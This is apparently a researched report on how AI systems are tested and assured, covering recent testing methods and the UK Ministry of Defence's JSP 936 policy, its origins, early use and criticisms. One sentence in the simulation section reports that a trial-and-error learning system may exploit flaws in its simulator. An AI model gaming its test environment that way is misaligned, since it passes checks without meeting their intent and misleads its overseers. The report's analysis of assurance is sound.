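Two recent methods help turn requirements into tests. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work and attaches a probability to each. A customer can use the result as a requirements document that states, for instance, how often the lorry will meet a sign at dusk. Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *MANGO*, use AI agents to turn instructions for robots into checks. "Store the bottle of water in the fridge" becomes four steps, from opening the door to closing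 it, each with its own check. Older tests checked only the end result, so they passed robots that dropped an object beside a cabinet and then happened to push it inside with the door. But MANGO assumes that the instruction conveys the goal and any important constraints, and its evaluation leaves out ambiguous instructions. Neither method traces a requirement to the part of a network that meets it.

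Even with a clear requirement, a computer can't tell whether the network has read a particular photograph correctly unless somebody supplies the answer, which limits the number of automatic tests. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids this with rules about how the answers to related inputs should compare, such as DeepTest's rule that added fog should not change the answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one such rule can serve for any number of tests without labels. But satisfying the rule is necessary for correctness, not sufficient, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A network that reads every sign as "50" would pass every fog test. The rule may also be wrong, since in thick enough fog the answer ought to change. Such mistakes arise because people often guess the rules or extract them from data,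 a weakness that *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls perennial.

Another option is to have an AI model grade the tests. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 1,032 videos of robot arms, half of which showed failures. Gemini had higher recall and GPT had higher precision. For both models, uncertainty correlated only weakly with error, so a tester could not use it to decide which verdicts a person should check. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may judge better, but testers would still need human answers to check them against. In a small preliminary trial, four other models called every video a success, so they had perfect recall but detected no failures.

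### Enough tests, and tests in simulation

A test score, like the drone's error rates, depends on the mix of conditions. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that gets 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs right. It would score 94 per cent on a test set that is nine-tenths cats, and 86 per cent on one that is nine-tenths dogs. Testing with similar numbers from each condition, as Dstl suggests, helps to find weak spots, but a team has to reweight the results to match how often each condition occurs in use before it can estimate the error rate there.

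Once the team knows the mix of conditions, Wiesbrock's method uses ordinary statistics to calculate how many tests are needed to support a given accuracy. The team must divide the conditions finely enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

A tester who checks the results after every test and stops when they look good can undermine a calculation that assumes a fixed number of tests. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary bet. They ask how likely the next test is to reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the chance is below a limit *u*. Each test multiplies the money by

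1 + *λ*(*u* − *x*)

where *x* is 1 for a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the stake. Take *u* = 0.05 and *λ* = 1. A test without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and a new failure multiplies it by 0.05. If the true chance is exactly 5 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 5 per cent, however often the tester looks. It takes 62 tests in a row without a new failure. One new failure wipes out 95 per cent of the money, so the full method averages over many stakes and starting points.

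Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI agents writing software, which contained 538 kinds of failure. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to put the chance of a new kind below 10 per cent. Using an automatic labeller with spot checks cut the number of reliable labels needed to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method can determine when to stop testing if the team knows how its tests differ from real use and can recognise a new kind of failure. It does not account for severity, so a scratched bumper counts the same as a fatal crash. No method based on sampling can rule out a disaster too rare to appear in the sample.

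Many tests have to take place in simulation, and good results there may not carry over to the road. SCSC warns that a system which learns by trial and error may exploit a flaw in its simulator, and that a separate simulator for testing may help but is expensive. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes ending simulated driving tests when new runs add little coverage and reveal few new kinds of failure, the margin of uncertainty around the estimated failure rate is small, and simulator artefacts stay below a threshold. These criteria show when more simulation would add little, but a simulator with no visible artefacts can still leave out real conditions, such as glare that hides a sign.

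*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) relies on real runs instead. After each batch, testers calculate an upper bound on the system's safety cost. They approve the system if the bound falls below a limit, or stop when they have used their budget. Under the method's assumptions, the chance of approving an unsafe system stays below a chosen level. The simulator doesn't have to copy the real world perfectly, but testers must run an unproven system there, which is hardest to justify where failure is most dangerous.

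### Systems that fail together, and the price of confidence

Two systems can each pass their own tests but fail when they meet. For example, two driverless lorries might reach a crossroads and each wait for the other. Telling every lorry to give way causes this deadlock, and also lets an enemy stop a convoy by pretending to be traffic. If a team has to consider 100 situations for one lorry, it has to consider 10,000 combinations for two and a million for three. Dstl asked which system is at fault when two fail in this way and which should change, and said there were no good answers.

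*SUNRISE* (2026) sets out a common framework for producing and assessing safety evidence about connected and cooperative vehicles, which could help to reveal such clashes. Li and colleagues leave interacting agents to future work, because a tester would first have to establish how each agent's behaviour depends on the others'. Even with better tests, the lorries' owners would still have to agree who pays for the change. They could settle that in advance with shared rules of priority and a contract that names who must fix a conflict.

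The remaining question is how much assurance a given risk warrants. Hawkins and colleagues take the acceptable risk as an input, and suggest deriving it from existing systems, safety standards or the views of experts and users. SCSC offers an illustrative scheme with two levels of criticality, but in 2022 it did not yet consider its objectives proven through use. More recent work helps people build or judge a case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies a newer form of the claims, arguments and evidence that Adelard used. AVSC (2025) gives guidance on judging whether the claims in a driverless vehicle's safety case are credible and well supported.

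The new stopping rules also leave the question open, because their users must choose the tolerances. *AdaStop* (2026) makes that choice explicit by stopping testing when the chance that the next test finds a fault falls below the cost of a test divided by the value of finding a fault. If a test costs £2 and finding a fault is worth £1,000, testing should stop when that chance drops below one in 500. For a fault that could kill someone, the threshold depends on the value placed on a life, which test results cannot determine. When a team cannot argue convincingly for enough confidence, Dstl advises it to consider putting safety under the control of technology that does not use AI.

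## From research to policy: JSP 936 and its use, 2022–2026

In June 2022, six months after Dstl published its assurance guide, the Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI. They concern a system's effects on people, human responsibility for it, understanding of how it works, the prevention of bias and harm, and reliability. A principle such as reliability is too general for an engineer to test, so the ministry turned the principles into instructions in JSP 936. It had issued these instructions to its own staff by May 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The public version of Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), came out that November.

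In Part 1, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice. The rules cover AI that the ministry develops or buys for a defence need, from software that recognises objects in surveillance images to language models used in personnel work. Part 2 was to supply the guidance.

### What the ministry requires of a system

The Ministry of Defence accepts that machine learning often breaks the traceability of requirements. When a behaviour is learned, the team must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. For the rule that the driverless lorry must recognise a stop sign from 50 metres, the team can show that its data requirements specify signs at that distance in rain, at dusk and behind hedges, that the loss function penalises a missed sign heavily, and that the trained network passes tests on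 each condition. Ashmore gave much the same advice in 2019. Somebody still has to judge whether the resulting argument is good enough.

As in Dstl's 2019 guide, the data must come in three sets, for training, tuning and a final check. A separate team makes the final check, using what the ministry calls verification data. Keeping the sets separate is compulsory, but collecting the verification data separately is only recommended, "where possible". If the team simply divides the pictures from the photographers who worked only by day, all three sets will contain only daylight pictures, and the independent check won't reveal the gap that the developers missed.

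Another rule partly makes up for this. Tests must cover the whole operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work), along with its boundaries and realistic edge cases. The team must also show that the system behaves safely outside the domain. If a lorry's domain ends where fog cuts visibility to 100 metres, testers might try it at 110, 100 and 90 metres. At 90, the lorry no longer has to read signs, but it must still behave safely. An enemy may push a system out of its domain on purpose, so the team has to consider whether the system should then shut down or keep going, since a lorry that stops under fire may be in more danger than one that drives on.

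After an update, the team must test old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can make a network worse at tasks it used to do well. Suppose engineers retrain the lorry's network to recognise snow-covered signs, and that one sign in ten in the test set has snow on it, compared with only one in 100 on the lorry's routes.

| Signs missed | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | 1% | 4% |
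| Snow-covered signs | 60% | 5% |
| All signs in the test set | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| All signs on the lorry's routes | 1.6% | 4.0% |

The overall test score improves, but the lorry now misses two and a half times as many signs on the road. Separate results for the old behaviour show this decline.

Once a system is in service, the ministry requires its users to monitor its performance, and to monitor its surroundings to confirm that it is still inside its domain. The users decide how often to do so. Performance is harder to monitor, because a lorry that fails to detect a sign will not log a mistake unless something else detects the sign.

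Where AI replaces a person or an older system, the team may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This avoids inventing a target, but the old risk may be uncertain. Suppose army drivers had four accidents in two million miles, or two per million. If accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is about 0.5 to 5.1 per million miles. A driverless lorry with five accidents per million miles could therefore be no worse than the drivers, or it could have about nine times their accident rate. Even if the totals are equal, the victims may differ, for instance if the lorry hits fewer cars and more cyclists.

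The ministry also recognises "assurance risk", the risk that the assurance process is inadequate. Its causes include imprecise requirements, lost traceability, excessive complexity and behaviour that changes in use, most of which Dstl had described in 2021. The ministry forbids the use of AI where these causes present too much risk, but does not define "too much".

### The evidence for Dstl's contribution

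The firmest link between Dstl's research and JSP 936 is the policy's footnote 17, which cites the 2019 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson as the source of the four properties that data should have. Ashmore worked at Dstl, so the survey was partly Dstl's work.

Other passages of JSP 936 resemble Dstl's 2021 guide. Dstl advised testing on the operational hardware and retesting when it changes. The ministry requires teams to analyse any difference between the test system and the final one, and to show that performance holds after a substantive change such as a new processor. Both documents also distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones that follow a program. These similarities are weaker evidence of influence than a citation, because careful safety engineers could have reached the same advice independently.

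The public text does not name Dstl as an author. A director general at the ministry owns the policy. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets policy, manages it with the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance. A senior AI scientist and a human factors specialist from Dstl did have access to the people involved when they attended the ministry's ethics panel two months before publication, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). But the ministry had already issued the policy internally by then, so their attendance is not evidence that they shaped the first version.

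The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) list Steven Meers both as technical strategy leader for Dstl's AI and data science work and as head of research at the Defence AI Centre. He therefore held posts in both the laboratory and a body that manages the policy, at least after its publication. Together, these documents show that the policy uses Dstl's research and that the organisations worked closely together, but they do not show who drafted the policy.

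*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's first report on how JSP 936 was working, gives Dstl's account of what assurance is and why an organisation needs it, and refers readers to the 2021 guide for more detail.

### The first years of use

That report, from October 2025, summarises statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers. JSP 936 requires each defence organisation to appoint one, and 17 had done so, including the Army, the Royal Navy and Dstl. The officers make sure their organisation has the right processes and people, but they do not test or certify systems.

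The Ministry of Defence says its progress is at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some had adapted the central assurance framework to their own work. In every statement, the biggest challenge was the supply of qualified and experienced people. Turning the policy into instructions for particular uses was still under way. The ministry concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity, but it relies on the organisations' own accounts. The report contains no test results, and no examples of systems that an organisation rejected or restricted because the evidence was too weak. Such examples would be better evidence of whether the rules affect what organisations do.

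The Military Aviation Authority, for example, has issued more specific advice. Its notice, MAA (2025), recommends that early machine-learning components in aircraft stay fixed after training and work within a defined domain. It also suggests designing the aircraft to depend less on them. These measures avoid some of the hardest problems, since a fixed model cannot drift through further learning, although its surroundings may still change.

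Dstl also helped make a set of AI ethics cards, which prompt development teams to discuss the ministry's principles early in a project. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies the cards, they do not replace an ethical risk assessment. The cards refer to a risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936, which the page described as closed to the public. Outside teams could ask their contact at the ministry or Dstl for access. Another page, *The UK's AI Principles*, recommends starting with a "Five Question Primer" in Part 2 and mentions a library of past cases that may also be closed. Suppliers can therefore read the ministry's requirements, but may need an inside contact to see how other teams met them.

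The ministry had planned to develop Part 2 during 2024. Some practical guidance has since become public in another form, the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook includes templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits, and for system cards, which cover the system around it. The handbook also sets out what evidence to gather at each stage and when to escalate a problem. Its legal and ethical part was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

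Part 1 was due for review within two years, by November 2026. In early December 2026 the 2024 text still appeared to be the current public version. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the ministry had begun to rethink its approach a year earlier. At the meeting on 3 December 2025, outside experts asked for more attention to cyber security and to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They also wanted an updated policy document to explain "AI assurance". In a discussion of software that supports targeting decisions, participants suggested tracking where different AI systems had informed many smaller actions, and how people had checked them. JSP 936 mostly calls for evidence about one system at a time, so a chain of small errors across several approved systems could go unnoticed.

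### Language models and withheld evidence

Several of these requirements are harder to meet with language models. The policy covers language models that the Ministry of Defence adopts for a defence need, but it exempts common office tools when the material they produce carries little risk. Users of exempt tools remain responsible for checking the output. The ministry warns that language models can produce wrong answers credible enough to mislead, and it tells teams to identify other sources of information for operators who take advice from AI.

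Checking by users is a safeguard, and it needs evidence that it works. For example, a model might summarise 1,000 reports and make a plausible mistake in 20. If readers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, four get through. If months of good summaries make readers less careful and they catch only half, ten get through. A test of the model alone would not detect this change, because the model is the same.

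*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. JSP 936 requires staff to disclose in a document that they used AI to make it. Without central records, the ministry cannot easily tell how often staff comply or how many errors they miss.

Civil departments have a similar problem. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines how GPT-4o sorts 1,200 questions to the prime minister into 21 topics, comparing the results of eight setups with human labels. It argues that even when a person makes the final decision, relying on the model's output still needs to be justified. It also finds that organisations are expected to test AI outputs under British and European rules, but that the rules do not specify the measures or pass marks.

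Bought models are also harder to assure because their makers may not reveal how they work or what data they were trained on. CETaS (2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, had already listed opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of using industry's AI for national security. The ministry requires the same confidence in bought AI as in its own, a rule that defence minister Luke Pollard repeated in an answer to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). The policy also requires teams to document where all the training and test data came from, which they cannot do for a language model whose maker keeps its training data secret.

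The team can still test the model from outside. It should write new questions and keep them private, because the model's training data may have included any published test, and the team has no way to check. Even then, the results apply only to the version and the kinds of question tested. If the supplier changes the model on its own computers, the team may not know that it needs to retest. A contract can require notice of changes, access to older versions and help with investigating failures. The Ministry of Defence tells teams to consider access to data and algorithms when they draw up contracts, but does not make access compulsory. If a supplier refuses, the team can use the model for a narrower task, find another supplier or do without AI.

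Many organisations are not yet well placed to bargain with suppliers. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2025 report, they need more consistent contract terms and more experts, and some lack the maturity to judge what they are buying. The Ministry also praises suppliers who built in ethical and safety checks from the start. It suggests supplier questionnaires and model cards, which help willing suppliers present evidence but cannot make up for evidence that a supplier withholds. Disputes can also arise when a supplier's limits on how customers may use its model conflict with what the armed forces need. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* works through a fictional case of this kind, in which fast procurement adds to the pressure.

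### Whether a policy can rest on unsettled tests

JSP 936 depends on test evidence, but Dstl had shown in 2021 that nobody knew in general how much testing was enough. The policy does not solve this problem. It provides no scale of dependability, and recommends that teams support their claim to have tested enough with measures such as coverage of the domain and of the model's internal structure. Ashmore and colleagues had found in 2019 that no measure of structural coverage was of proven value.

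In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a review of the difficulties in applying JSP 936 (summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*). They identify eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, and conclude that the policy provides a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Their review interprets the directive's requirements, so it shows where projects are likely to struggle but does not measure how often they do.

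The Ministry of Defence anticipated the objection and called the policy an "aiming point" in its cover note, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply. Risk owners must judge the evidence case by case, and the most serious ethical risks go to a top official or, exceptionally, to a minister.

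This is a good answer to anyone who wants a single pass mark, because a tool that sorts spare parts and a weapon that selects targets need different evidence. Waiting for a complete theory of testing would also deprive the forces of useful systems. The answer is less convincing when a system is dangerous and there is little evidence about it. To judge its risk, even a senior officer needs to know how likely it is to fail, which the tests could not establish. The officer can assume a high failure rate, limit the system's use until that rate would be tolerable, or refuse it. All three are possible under JSP 936, but so is approval based on an optimistic guess, and the public rules include no stated safeguard against that.

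### Secrecy, skills and oversight

Outside critics doubt that the ministry's internal checks are strong enough. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and openness about how the ministry uses AI, and warn about Britain's dependence on American technology. JSP 936 already makes much testing mandatory, but outsiders cannot see whether teams do it or what they find.

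The ministry says it will be as open as security allows. It has published Part 1 of JSP 936, the officers' report and the minutes of its ethics panel. These contain a good deal about procedures but very little about individual systems. Some secrecy is justified, because a list of the conditions in which a sensor fails would help an enemy. That reason applies less to figures such as how many systems were assessed and how many the ministry refused.

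The ministry largely agrees with its critics about skills. It is recruiting specialists, training existing staff and forming teams that mix officials with contractors. The shortage matters more as buying speeds up. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken 6.5 years on average, but in April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Testing can continue after a contract is signed, but the team has only those three months to secure its rights to evidence. It also could not gather much evidence from trials in that time. Completing the 300,000 failure-free flying hours in the earlier drone example within 90 days would require 139 drones flying day and night.

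Oversight has drawn the sharpest criticism. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* discusses an American strike in February 2026 that killed at least 157 people at a school in Iran. Citing a Bloomberg investigation, the campaign group reports that some American staff relied too much on their targeting system's AI and expected it to flag out-of-date information. JSP 936 did not apply to that system, but it addresses the same danger. Teams must tell operators what conditions a system is designed for, and training should cover its limits. Britain is developing its own AI-enabled targeting network, and its operators will need to remember those limits under pressure.

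The Ministry of Defence points to its senior officers, their annual statements and top-level approval of the riskiest uses, all of which are internal. Its ethics panel includes outsiders, but the ministry describes the panel as advisory, with no power to make decisions. In December 2025 the panel met for the first time in ten months, and its members asked to meet more often. Drone Wars has since reported that the ministry replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, although the ministry's page on the panel mentioned no replacement in August 2026. Drone Wars also reports that ministers gave a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, but does not specify whether these extend to JSP 936.
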